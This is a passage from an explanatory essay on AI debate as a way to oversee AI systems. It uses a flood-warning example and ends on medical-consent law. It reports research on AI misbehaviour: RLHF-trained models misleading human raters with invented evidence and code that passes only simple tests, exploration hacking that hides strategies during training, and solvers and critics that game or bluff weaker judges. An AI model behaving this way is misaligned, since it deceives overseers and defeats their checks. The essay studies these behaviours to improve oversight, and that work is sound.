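3. The judge looks up the prover's value for step 1, which is "no", and its two inputs, which are both "yes". "Yes *and* yes" can't give "no", so the prover loses.

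Steps 3 and 4 also have wrong values, but they follow correctly from the mistake in step 1, so naming either would not have helped the critic. Whenever the final answer is wrong and the starting facts are right, there is a step like step 1 to name, because the earliest wrong step has correct inputs and its value contradicts them. If the prover has written everything correctly, the critic has nothing to name.

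The judge reads five bits: two to learn which of the four steps the critic means, one for the prover's value, and two for the inputs. For a computation with *s* steps, the judge reads at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits. That is 23 bits for a million steps (2²⁰), less information than three typed characters, and 33 bits for a billion steps.

Without a critic, a judge who checks 10 random steps of a 1,000-step argument will find a single flaw 1% of the time, and would have to check 500 steps to have an even chance. If a critic knows where the flaw is and points to it, the judge needs to check only one step. Flooding the judge with claims also stops being a good strategy, because every false claim gives the critic another error to point out.

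Cross-examination depends on the prover committing itself before the critic replies. Irving and colleagues found that commitment also helped the honest side in a small test with an AI judge that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% when the liar did not have to.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that no other method can do much better. A judge who reads 20 bits, choosing each one based on those before it, can reach only about a million places in the debate and the starting facts. So if any of a million starting facts might change the answer, the judge needs to read at least about 20 bits. Choosing at random what to read saves at most three bits.

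Their main theorem extends the method to every question that debate can settle efficiently. Even if judging the debate would take a long computation, the prover can write out that computation and the critic can choose a step for the judge to check. The amount the judge has to read then grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

Counting the bits a judge checks doesn't measure how long the check takes, though, and few real steps are as simple as "yes *and* yes". *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example closer to ordinary work. An AI system has written a large change to a program. The critic says that one function returns the wrong value, and the prover traces through the function to defend it. The critic then objects to one library call, the prover cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies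 that the installed version is different. The judge can look up which version is installed without reading the code.

### What the result assumes

The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so the critic always finds the flaw. In practice, the value of a check depends heavily on the critic's skill. Suppose the official thinks there is a 30% chance that the system's analysis contains a serious flaw, and the step the critic names turns out to be sound. If the critic finds 90% of serious flaws, the chance that there is one falls to about 4% (0.03 ÷ 0.73). If it finds only 10% of them, the chance falls only to about 28%. The town could measure the critic's success rate in the dry season by planting mistakes in old analyses and counting how many it catches.

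That test would miss a critic that holds back when it matters. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) discuss *exploration hacking*, in which a system in training avoids certain strategies so that the training won't reinforce them. For example, it might hide a good counterargument from people by never using it. They had only early ideas for ruling this out, and did not think anyone could yet use debate to make a strong case that a system is safe.

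The judge also has to be able to settle one step without the rest, which is easy with logic gates but hard with sentences. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates between people about physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. When the honest debater challenged a claim, the dishonest one often said that they had meant something else. The team's remedy, which they also called cross-examination, was to question separate copies of the opponent, saved when it made the claim. The copies can't communicate, so a debater that has left its meaning vague will tend to give inconsistent answers. The researchers could only approximate this with human debaters.

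Paltering causes a similar problem. When every step of a misleading argument is true, the critic has no false step to name. *Debate update*, a follow-up by Barnes and Christiano, describes adding a question to each round about which answer the claims support, so that the critic can challenge the implication. The critic could use this question against the flood system's true but misleading remark about the upstream gauge.

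The judge must also be right about the specific step the opponent chooses, not just about most steps. If the official would misjudge 1% of steps, a sound argument with 1,000 steps would contain about ten that they would get wrong, and a dishonest critic that could predict one of them would win by naming it. Irving and colleagues worry particularly about steps that conflict with what the judge already believes. An official who is sure the embankment can't fail may reject a sound step that implies it can.

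Adding more checks doesn't solve this. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyse a person who questions a single AI system and rejects its claim as soon as one check fails. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to get through, but also gives the person another chance to reject a true one by mistake. If the person carries out each check correctly 95% of the time, a true claim is guaranteed only a 77% chance of passing five checks (0.95⁵).

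Finally, the judge needs access to the starting facts. As Irving and colleagues point out, nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin stays hidden. Debate therefore can't help the official check the warden's report of seepage.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this. An *obfuscated argument* is a long false argument whose flaw neither debater can find with feasible effort. Barnes and Christiano described the problem in 2020, using the example of RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. Suppose a dishonest prover says the number is prime. It picks a value and splits its claim into two, that no prime factor lies below the value and that none lies above it. The critic can run a quick test showing the number is not prime, so it knows one of the two claims is false. But if it could reliably tell which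 one, it could factor the number, which is much harder.

The critic must do more than say that there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest critic could say the same about any long, true argument. Whether or not the critic is honest, the judge sees a complicated argument in which nearly every step they might check is sound, with one debater saying that it is probably fine and the other that it probably isn't.

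Barnes and Christiano admit that the example is artificial, because a judge might learn to distrust arguments of that form. They were more worried by their debates about physics, where they could build obfuscated arguments for every question they were studying. The debater picks a claim that would help its case and that has about a 50% chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues for that claim, then repeats this with others. Soon the case rests on many plausible claims, some of them false, and even the debater doesn't know which.

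They concluded that debate can only establish what a judge could have found out by checking steps at random, which works if the argument is short enough or if it would take many flaws to overturn it. This leaves out a lot of what experts know. Thirty years of watching embankments may justify a hydrologist's 90% confidence that the embankment will fail, even if the hydrologist can't write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

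Doubly-efficient debate (2023) avoids obfuscated arguments by making the prover write out the whole case in steps that a person could judge. This keeps the honest debater's work manageable, even against an opponent with far more computing power. But the debater has to spell out everything, including the parts that nobody disputes. For a large piece of software, this would mean documenting how and why every part works.

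### Letting the critic be unsure

In *Prover-estimator debate*, the prover breaks its claim into parts, as before, but its opponent, now called the *estimator*, only has to say how likely each part is to be true, rather than find the flaw. The prover must then pick a part where the estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that part, and finally the judge's own answer determines who was closer.

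Suppose the prover claims that the river will stay within its banks along each of ten stretches. Both systems can calculate from the volume of water that it will overflow somewhere, but neither can work out where. A critic that had to name the stretch would be wrong nine times out of ten. An estimator can instead assume that exactly one stretch will fail, with each equally likely, and assign every stretch a 90% chance of holding. If the prover then claims that 90% is too low for some stretch, it gains 0.1 when the stretch holds and loses 0.9 when it doesn't. Its average gain is zero (0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0), so it no longer benefits from the false argument.

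In a longer debate, the rules also compare the estimator's figure for a claim with the figures it later gives for the claim's parts. The prover earns points by predicting the direction of any mismatch. The rewards grow each round, so an estimator that bluffs early loses more when the prover exposes it later.

These rules can also penalise a true argument. Suppose the river will stay within its banks everywhere, and a dishonest estimator gives the same 90% figures. An honest prover can pick any stretch and gain 0.1. With a thousand stretches it would gain only 0.001, barely more than the zero a false argument earns. When an argument fails if any one of its thousand parts fails, the estimator can spread its doubt too thinly for the prover to gain much by picking any one part.

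Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be *stable*, which they measure with a number, ρ. If each part of an argument has at most some small chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most ρ times that chance of being wrong. For the claim about ten stretches, ρ is 10. But suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find it effective, and the claim is that most do. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be flawed before the majority disappeared (1/6 ÷ 2/3), so ρ is only 4, however many studies there are. The first version of this work, from 2025, defined stability in a way that left an error in its main theorem. Three researchers who then joined the project found and fixed the error.

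If the prover can't find a stable way to break up its argument, it loses, even if it is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that this makes the method less useful but not less safe, since it doesn't reward false conclusions. But in the flood case, rejecting a true warning leaves people in the path of the water. The town would have to decide in advance what to do when the system recommends evacuation but its argument is too unstable to pass.

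Mathematical proofs are usually unstable, because one bad step invalidates the whole proof. The paper suggests that future methods could check proof steps in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs, and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

### Sampling from a sturdy argument

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler method for the same kind of argument. The prover breaks its claim into parts and says which are true. The critic can then either show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the prover loses immediately, or pick a part at random for further debate.

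Suppose the prover says that two-thirds of the published papers on a question support its claim, when at most half do. At least a quarter of the papers it counts as support must be flawed or fail to support the claim, so a random pick from them has at least a 25% chance of finding a bad one. Ten random picks would catch the lie at least 94% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰), compared with 1% for a single flaw among 1,000 steps. But if the prover relies on 50 papers out of 99, a single bad one would overturn its majority, and the critic might have to check all 50. The new rules let the critic reject that argument for being too sensitive.

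The critic only has to understand how the parts support the conclusion. It no longer has to know which parts are false, or even how likely they are to be false. It calculates a probability of picking each part, giving higher probabilities to the parts that matter more to the conclusion.

Li and colleagues' guarantee is also stronger, because it holds for each individual question. Prover-estimator debate works on average over many questions, which may be enough for training, but the official is asking only about tonight. In Li and colleagues' method, honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, while in prover-estimator debate the estimator's winning reply depends on how the prover plays. Li and colleagues expect this difference to make training more reliable.

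An argument with several levels still takes a lot of judging. With three levels and a ρ of 4 at each, one run has at least a 1 in 64 (4³) chance of catching a false claim. About 190 runs, each ending in one human judgement, would catch it 95% of the time. That is far fewer than the roughly 970,000 claims at the bottom of an argument with 99 parts at each level, but too many to judge in five minutes. Li and colleagues prove that no other method can do substantially better if it can only use human judgement by asking one question at a time. They doubt that anyone could get round this limit by "reading the code" of human judgement.

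The flood forecast suits this method fairly well. If a flood with everyone in place is four times as bad as an evacuation, evacuating is worthwhile above a 25% chance of flooding. The system reports that 40% of its simulations end in a flood. If the true figure is 25% or less, at least three-eighths of the reported floods are wrong (15 ÷ 40). Five reported floods picked at random would then include a wrong one about 90% of the time.

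Some assumptions affect every simulation, such as whether the town's pumps will fail. If the conclusion depends on one of these, the prover should list it as a separate part, which raises ρ from about 2.7 to 3.7. An argument can therefore pass if it rests on a few critical assumptions, but not if it rests on hundreds.

### A verdict without understanding

Judges in these debates may not know why the winning answer is right, or even what it means. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow it down to whether a free functor is unique. They agree that it is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. A judge who has never heard of these terms can still see that the free functor must be unique. The debater that denied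 it can't switch to another objection, because it had said this was the *first* mistake in the proof. Irving and colleagues expect the example to make readers uneasy.

Other researchers want more from debate. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about debates between AI systems, the AI researcher Sam Bowman hopes for answers that trace back to a point where "the human fully understood why that answer is correct". The person would then use the AI as a tool and defer to it very little. This aim is more attractive, but it requires explaining the whole argument, which an official with five minutes doesn't have time to hear.

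A verdict can still be justified without this understanding. The official can reason that the critic would have gained by naming a false step, that it is good at finding them, and that the step it named was sound, so the analysis is probably sound too. Similarly, in tennis tournaments that let players challenge line calls, a spectator can trust the score without seeing where every ball landed, because each player had a reason to challenge bad calls. Someone who reads about a court case may accept the verdict because the defence had the chance to test the evidence, but would trust it much less on learning that the defence lawyer had not been paying attention.

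This differs from trusting an expert because the official doesn't have to think that either system is honest. The two systems only have to be really opposed, and the critic has to be good at its job. But the official can't check either condition during the emergency, so that part of the justification still depends on tests someone else has run. If both systems are copies of one model, they may also share a blind spot and both miss the mistake.

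Irving and colleagues point out that debate differs from a court in two ways. The debaters choose which answers to defend, so nobody has to argue for a false one. And one flaw defeats an argument, even if the opponent leaves its other points unanswered. The researchers worry that human judges will find the second rule unnatural. For example, an official who has just seen a frightening photograph may still believe that the district will flood, even after the critic has shown that the forecast rests on a false gauge reading.

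Cross-examination preserves the official's rational agency in one respect, because they respond to reasons they can assess, namely a step they have checked and a contest whose rules they know. Explaining the method to them doesn't weaken it, since their confidence depends on knowing that the critic wanted to win. A system that tried to frighten or hurry them would gain little as long as they kept to checking the step.

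But the official's reasons for believing the forecast are mostly about the contest, not the river. If the warden calls a minute later to say the seepage has got worse, an official who knows only that step 612,408 was sound can't tell whether this changes the forecast. They can explain the decision to the nursing home only by saying that one system failed to find a mistake in the other's work. Someone who understood two good reasons for the forecast could do more with the warden's news, even if they had weaker grounds for believing the forecast to begin with.

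The official could also lose part of a decision that is theirs to make. If the two systems debate whether to evacuate, the critic may narrow the dispute to a gauge reading. The official then decides whether to evacuate the whole district by looking up a number, without weighing the danger of moving frail people at night. The town can avoid this by limiting the debate to the chance of a flood and leaving the rest of the decision to the official.

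## Experiments with judges who have little time

In theory, debate leaves the judge with one short check, which they get right. Researchers have tested how well people and weaker AI models judge a short case in practice, whether it comes from one system or from two that disagree. Their results are easier to follow if we separate persuasion, which is how often judges accept what they hear, from accuracy, which is how often their verdicts are right. A flood system that learns to write more convincing warnings will persuade more officials, but their decisions will improve only if most of the extra warnings they accept are true.

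### Three minutes with a persuasive answer

Developers often train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developers train the first model to get high predicted ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers harder to catch.

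In the reading test, 35 people had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a passage. They saw the passage, two possible answers, and the model's choice with its argument. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which is more than most people can read in three minutes. In the programming test, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases.

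Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, using either ratings of arguments about similar passages or the general preferences of chatbot users. After training, people accepted wrong answers much more often in all three tests:

| Test | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
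| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The paper's abstract gives the increases as 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, people accepted wrong answers about 59% more often in the first reading test and 62% more often in programming.

Training barely improved the models at either task. In the first reading test, the share of people's verdicts that were wrong rose from 42.9% before training to 58.5% after it, which is worse than chance. People were no less careful with the trained model. Readers used the full three minutes for both versions, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

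A reader's approval is weaker evidence that an answer is right when readers accept more of the wrong answers. Suppose half of a system's answers are right and readers accept 80% of those. If they also accept 41% of the wrong ones, about 66% of the answers they accept are right (80 ÷ 121). If they accept 65% of the wrong ones, about 55% are right (80 ÷ 145).

The trained reading model argued more consistently for wrong answers, and readers found its invented evidence more convincing. The programming model wrote tangled programs that passed the three to five tests a student with ten minutes typically tried but failed others. Wen and colleagues had rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests, not for human ratings, because they had noticed that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

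When they rewarded models for correct answers instead, the models got better at the tasks and misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, not training as such. All the models were small, with about seven billion parameters. Nobody varied the time limits, so we can't tell from the experiment how much more time would have helped. Still, a town that trained its flood system on officials' five-minute ratings would be using much the same method.

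### Training a system to be checkable

Rewarding only correct answers can cause a different problem. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model this way on grade-school maths problems. It became good at them, but its solutions grew longer and eventually made little sense. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on.

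Kirchner and colleagues' remedy was *checkability training*, a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples that the prover wrote in earlier rounds.
2. The prover learns to convince that verifier while playing one of two roles. In the *helpful* role, it earns a reward for solutions that are convincing and correct. In the *sneaky* role, it earns a reward for solutions that are convincing and wrong.

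The next verifier then learns from the new sneaky solutions, so the same tricks stop working. Without the sneaky role, the verifier would encounter few convincing wrong solutions in training and might never learn to ignore a confident style.

The game never used people's judgements, but over successive rounds, contractors working under time limits judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the ones the model wrote before training, and many more of them were correct. Sneaky solutions became harder to catch, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The verifier also had to be the right size. Training worked well when the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but became unstable when it had a ten-thousandth. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the resulting solutions were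 hard to follow.

Training for checkability lowered accuracy, an effect Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the checkable model solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the one trained only to be correct.

Whether the checkable model's lower accuracy is worth accepting depends on how well the reader catches mistakes. Suppose a reader accepts every correct solution from the checkable model and catches 90% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 solutions, they accept 60 right ones and 4 wrong ones, so about 94% of what they accept is right. If the same reader can't follow the other model's solutions and accepts them all, 80% of what they accept is right. But with the checkable model, the reader also has 36 problems with no usable answer. In the flood case, each of those would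 be a night when the official rejects the forecast and still has to decide.

Kim and Lee tried to avoid this drawback by giving the two jobs to different models. A *solver* learns only to get the right answer. A *translator* then rewrites the solution in a form that a small verifier can check, while keeping the solver's answer. The translator also has a sneaky role, in which it argues for a wrong answer. In its honest role, it can earn a positive reward only when the solver was right, so it isn't rewarded for making the solver's mistakes look convincing.

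On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%. A model that Kim and Lee trained by a method similar to Kirchner and colleagues' was right only 22.3% of the time. They suggest that this model may have done badly partly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof. They did not test the translations on people, and say only that the solutions generally became shorter and better organised.

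A translator's short version may also support the conclusion for different reasons than the long one. Kim and Lee check that the translator's answer matches the solver's, but they don't require its reasons to match. Kirchner and colleagues say explicitly that a legible solution lets a reader verify the answer, whatever reasoning the model used to find it. That is enough for a maths problem, where a valid proof establishes the answer. But in a flood forecast, a tidy argument from three gauges could hide that the estimate depends on an old survey of the embankment.

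### Debate about a text the judge can't see

A second speaker might expose the selective quotation that misled Wen and colleagues' readers, but the earliest experiments on this were discouraging. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) recount in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that Parrish and colleagues tried one- and two-turn debates in 2022, with people as both debaters and judges. The judges had limited time to answer hard reading questions, and the debates did not significantly improve their accuracy.

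Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had more success with longer debates about stories that the judges could not read. Two people who had read a science fiction story argued for different answers to a question about it. Each turn was limited to 750 characters, of which at most 250 could be quotations, which the software marked as genuine. This meant the debaters could reveal only about 1.8% of an average story in each round.

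The judge chose when to stop, and lost a little for every extra round. Their score was

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability they finally gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times they continued. For a judge at 80%, one more round would pay for itself if it raised the probability they gave to the right answer to about 83%.

Michael and colleagues compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues to the judge for one answer. The expert argued for the right answer half the time. The expert also had twice as much space per turn as a debater, so the judge could see as much argument per round as in a debate. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. The debates were also about a third shorter. Sessions averaged about 1,000 words, which an official could read in five minutes, though people took much longer to write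 them.

Only 19 people took part, and they served as both experts and judges. The team also added consultancy several months into the project, so the two conditions did not run side by side. But the mistakes suggest why an opponent helped. The consultant had obscured the relevant evidence in 52% of the mistaken verdicts after consultancy, and the honest debater had missed an important argument or quotation in 46% of those after debate. More skilled experts should therefore make consultancy worse and debate better. This fits the finding that debate was no better than consultancy when GPT-4 took the experts' place.

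Judges caused some of the errors themselves. In a third of the mistaken debate verdicts, they had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their minds, so the debaters had no chance to answer the judges' final reasoning. An official who has five minutes and changes sides in the fourth should probably use the remaining time to hear the reply.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had language models debate while less expert judges chose an answer. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with a simple baseline of 60%, and model judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48%. Making the debaters more persuasive, without telling them which answers were right, made the judges more accurate.

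Wen and colleagues found the opposite when they trained a single model to be persuasive on questions from the same collection. Their readers could consult the passage, so the two experiments are not directly comparable. But both results fit the idea that persuasive skill is less dangerous when an equally skilled rival can reply.

### Six hundred words about unfamiliar science

The judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment had almost no opinion about the answer beforehand, but a flood official usually has one. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested whether short debates could correct people who start out wrong.

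They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments. One pair was about whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only paid for exploratory research and given up. For each pair, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements in three turns each, with at most 100 words per turn. The judges had no fixed deadline, but each debate was at most 600 words long, which takes only two or three minutes to read.

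Across five experiments, Carro and colleagues analysed 507 people's judgements. The clearest comparison is between 92 people who read a debate and 80 who discussed the question with a single consultant:

| Result | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Average confidence before | 58% | 57% |
| Average confidence after | 68% | 73% |
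| Changed from wrong to right | 19 of 92 people | 16 of 80 people |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 of 92 people | 18 of 80 people |

The consultant changed more minds than the debate did, 34 people out of 80 compared with 23 out of 92. But the consultant moved people towards the wrong answer about as often as towards the right one, and left them more confident. A town that measured only how many officials changed their minds, or how sure they felt afterwards, would choose the consultant.

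The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but it brought accuracy to only 57.6%. With 92 people, chance could explain the difference between that and the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, and its nine-point lead at the end could be due to chance. The evidence that debate corrected mistakes is therefore stronger than the evidence that its judges ended up more accurate than the consultancy judges.

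After debate, confident judges were at least more often right. When Carro and colleagues combined these judges with others who had read a debate before a group discussion, 61% were right overall. Among the 28% who were at least 85% confident, three-quarters were right.

Combining several people's verdicts also helped. The researchers later grouped judges who had read the same debate into threes and counted their votes, giving more weight to confident ones. These groups were right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8% before the debate. Discussion did not improve accuracy, as 63.0% of people in the discussion groups were right after reading the debate and 62.2% after talking it over. A town with three officials on duty could have each one read the debate separately and vote, which takes little longer than having one person read it.

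### Critics and weaker models

Developers can't pay people to judge every answer during training, so they often use AI judges. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to several models. The results before and after debate varied widely:

| Judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

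Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, were statistically significant. Consultancy also made Claude Sonnet 4 less accurate.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for conditions that predict when debate helps. A stronger model wrote a program or solved a visual logic puzzle, and a critic said whether it agreed with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Unlike the judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment, this judge could see the whole problem. The critic was free to agree, so no model had to defend an answer it had assessed as wrong.

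Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by averaging how well they identified correct solutions and how well they identified incorrect ones. Judges scored 7 to 16 points higher with debate than with consultancy for three of the five pairs of models, and there was no clear difference for the other two. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting wrong solutions they would otherwise have accepted.

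In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and its presence made the judge check less. One judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It treated the objection as something to summarise rather than check. With only five pairs, this pattern is suggestive at best, but it is easy to imagine the same thing in a control room. If the critic objects that a gauge reading is six hours old, the official can check the time on the reading, or can note that the systems disagree and go with whichever sounds surer.

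A single critique gave nearly all the benefit. Judges who also read rebuttals reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. For a judge with five minutes, an answer followed by one objection may therefore be a better format than a long exchange, at least when they can check the objection.

### Debate as training

Irving and colleagues proposed debate mainly as a way to train honest systems, and Kenton and colleagues tested this in August 2026. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on maths problems, with a weaker model as the judge. In one condition, the judge saw only the solution, and the solver's reward increased with how often the judge accepted it. In the other, a critic also argued that the solution was wrong, and the critic's reward increased with how often the judge rejected the solution. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

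Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its answers got worse. It learned to insert comments that imitated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training, it did so almost every time. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer and the solver kept its gains. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

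The stability matters more than the two-point improvement because, in a field with no answer key, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and they should stop training.

The critic also had to be restrained, because in early trials with no word limit it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, since the judge favoured long ones. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training with current models will lead players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. By their account, Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

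To test a judge more like a hurried official, Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning privately and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then often bluffed, for instance by inventing quotations from the solution, and easily swayed the judge. When the solver could reply, accuracy was almost as high as it had been with the normal judge and only a critique. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals, but their successful judges were already checking the critic's claims. An official who can't check an objection may likewise need to hear a reply to it.

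### Why the results differ

The disagreement comes partly from whether judges could see the evidence. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%, because they had not read the story. They had a lot to gain from the debaters, who supplied facts they could not get any other way. Elasky and colleagues note that the advantage shrinks when judges can see the passage, which suggests that debate had helped partly by finding evidence for them. Carro and colleagues' model judges had probably been trained on many of the relevant facts, so they had less to learn from a debate. The flood official is in between, since they can see the river but not the gauge data or the simulations.

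The gap in skill between debaters and judge also matters, and it can be too small or too large. Carro and colleagues summarise a 2024 study by Kenton and others in which nothing was hidden from the judge. Debate offered little benefit over having the judge answer directly, and it could do harm if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. A judge with the same abilities as the critic learns little from it, while one that is too weak can't tell a good objection from a bluff. Gemma-3-4B's collapse is consistent with the judge being too weak. Carro and colleagues' human judges fit this explanation less well, because they presumably knew much less than the debaters and still improved. Carro and colleagues did not vary the gap directly, and they regard the explanation as tentative.

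Judges' prior beliefs affect both their accuracy before a debate and how much they can improve. Before the debates, Carro and colleagues asked people about the general topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist. Those who were right about this went from 62% to 70% correct on the specific question, while those who were wrong went from 20% to 44%. Debate helped the mistaken group more, but most of them still chose the wrong answer. Debate can still produce good results on topics where people already have opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), human judges were right 70.1% of the time after debates on claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Carro and colleagues' judges improved more but started lower, so the two debates should not be ranked by their final scores.

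Finally, the tasks are difficult in different ways. Carro and colleagues' questions were hard because few people knew the facts, but judges only had to choose between two short statements. For the reading questions, judges had to combine evidence from several parts of a story. In the programming and logic tasks, a judge could in principle work through the solution and find a definite error. A debate over a flood forecast would involve all of these difficulties, and one night's outcome can't prove the forecast probability right or wrong. An official who accepts a 40% forecast and sees no flood may have judged it well, so a town would have to score its officials' verdicts over many forecasts to learn whether debate had made them more accurate.

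## What must be said at once and what can come later

The flood system can also give part of its justification before the official decides and the rest on request or the next morning. The official eventually gets everything, but by then the evacuation may be over, so the official needs some facts before deciding. Doctors have a similar problem with patients who can't hear everything about an operation before agreeing to it, and the law of medical consent has the most developed answers.

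### What a patient has to hear first

In 1959, a surgeon operated on nineteen-year-old Jerry Canterbury's back without telling him about a roughly 1% risk of paralysis. The surgeon thought mentioning it might put patients off surgery they needed. After the operation, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed and became partly paralysed. He sued, and a US appeals court decided the case, *Canterbury v Spence*, in 1972.

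The court required doctors to disclose material risks, meaning those that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant. Doctors have to cover the dangers of the treatment, any alternatives, and what is likely to happen without treatment. They needn't mention dangers that most people know about or that the patient has already discovered. The court refused to require "full" disclosure, because it would be "prohibitive and unrealistic" to discuss every risk, however remote. It also refused to judge disclosure by the custom of the profession, since doctors would then control how much patients could know.

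A flood warning that followed this list would mention the danger of staying put, the danger of moving frail people, and the option of moving only the nursing home.

Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which gave her a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician kept this from her because most women who hear about the risk ask for a caesarean, which the obstetrician thought was against their interests. Her son suffered severe injuries at birth. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court ruled in her favour and adopted a test much like the American one. Under the court's test, a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would probably consider it significant.

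The American court had rejected a test based on whatever each patient finds significant, because doctors can hardly know that. The British addition avoids the problem by counting only concerns the doctor should be aware of. If the official has already asked twice about the nursing home's oxygen supply, the fact that its generator is in the basement is material, even if most officials wouldn't ask.

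Both courts considered what the listener would find significant, not what the speaker thinks should change the listener's mind. By that standard, the system's two recent false alarms are material even though the town has replaced the gauge that caused them.

An engineer might prefer a narrower test that counts a fact as material only if it would change the best decision. A system that applied this test to one fact at a time could leave out two facts that together would change the decision. Suppose evacuating is worthwhile above a 25% chance of flooding, and the system has two reassuring facts that aren't included in its 40% forecast: the town cleared the river channel last month, and the reservoir upstream has room to spare. Each multiplies the odds of a flood by 0.65, independently of the other. Either fact alone lowers the chance to about 30%, so evacuating is still better. Together they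 lower it to about 22%, so the official should wait. The American court's test covers this case because it includes a "risk or cluster of risks".

The Supreme Court also held that a percentage alone cannot determine whether a risk is material, since this depends on how bad the outcome would be and what the alternatives are. The lower court had focused on the small chance of a grave injury to the baby, but the Supreme Court pointed out that stuck shoulders are themselves an emergency and also endanger the mother. In the flood case, there might be a 2% chance that water reaches the nursing home's beds and a 40% chance that it cuts off the home. A system that reported only the 2% would be accurate but would omit most of what the official has to worry about.

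Giving more information doesn't always satisfy the duty. The Supreme Court has said that doctors don't fulfil it by "bombarding" patients with technical details they can't be expected to grasp, or by routinely asking for a signature. The same objection applies to a system that presents 37 claims in five minutes.

Critics of the British rule argued that doctors don't have time for these discussions in an ordinary consultation. The court replied that the law has to make hurried doctors pause. That is a good answer in a clinic, where a doctor can usually book another appointment, but there is no time to pause when the river is rising. The town therefore has to decide beforehand which facts are material.

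### When nobody can consent

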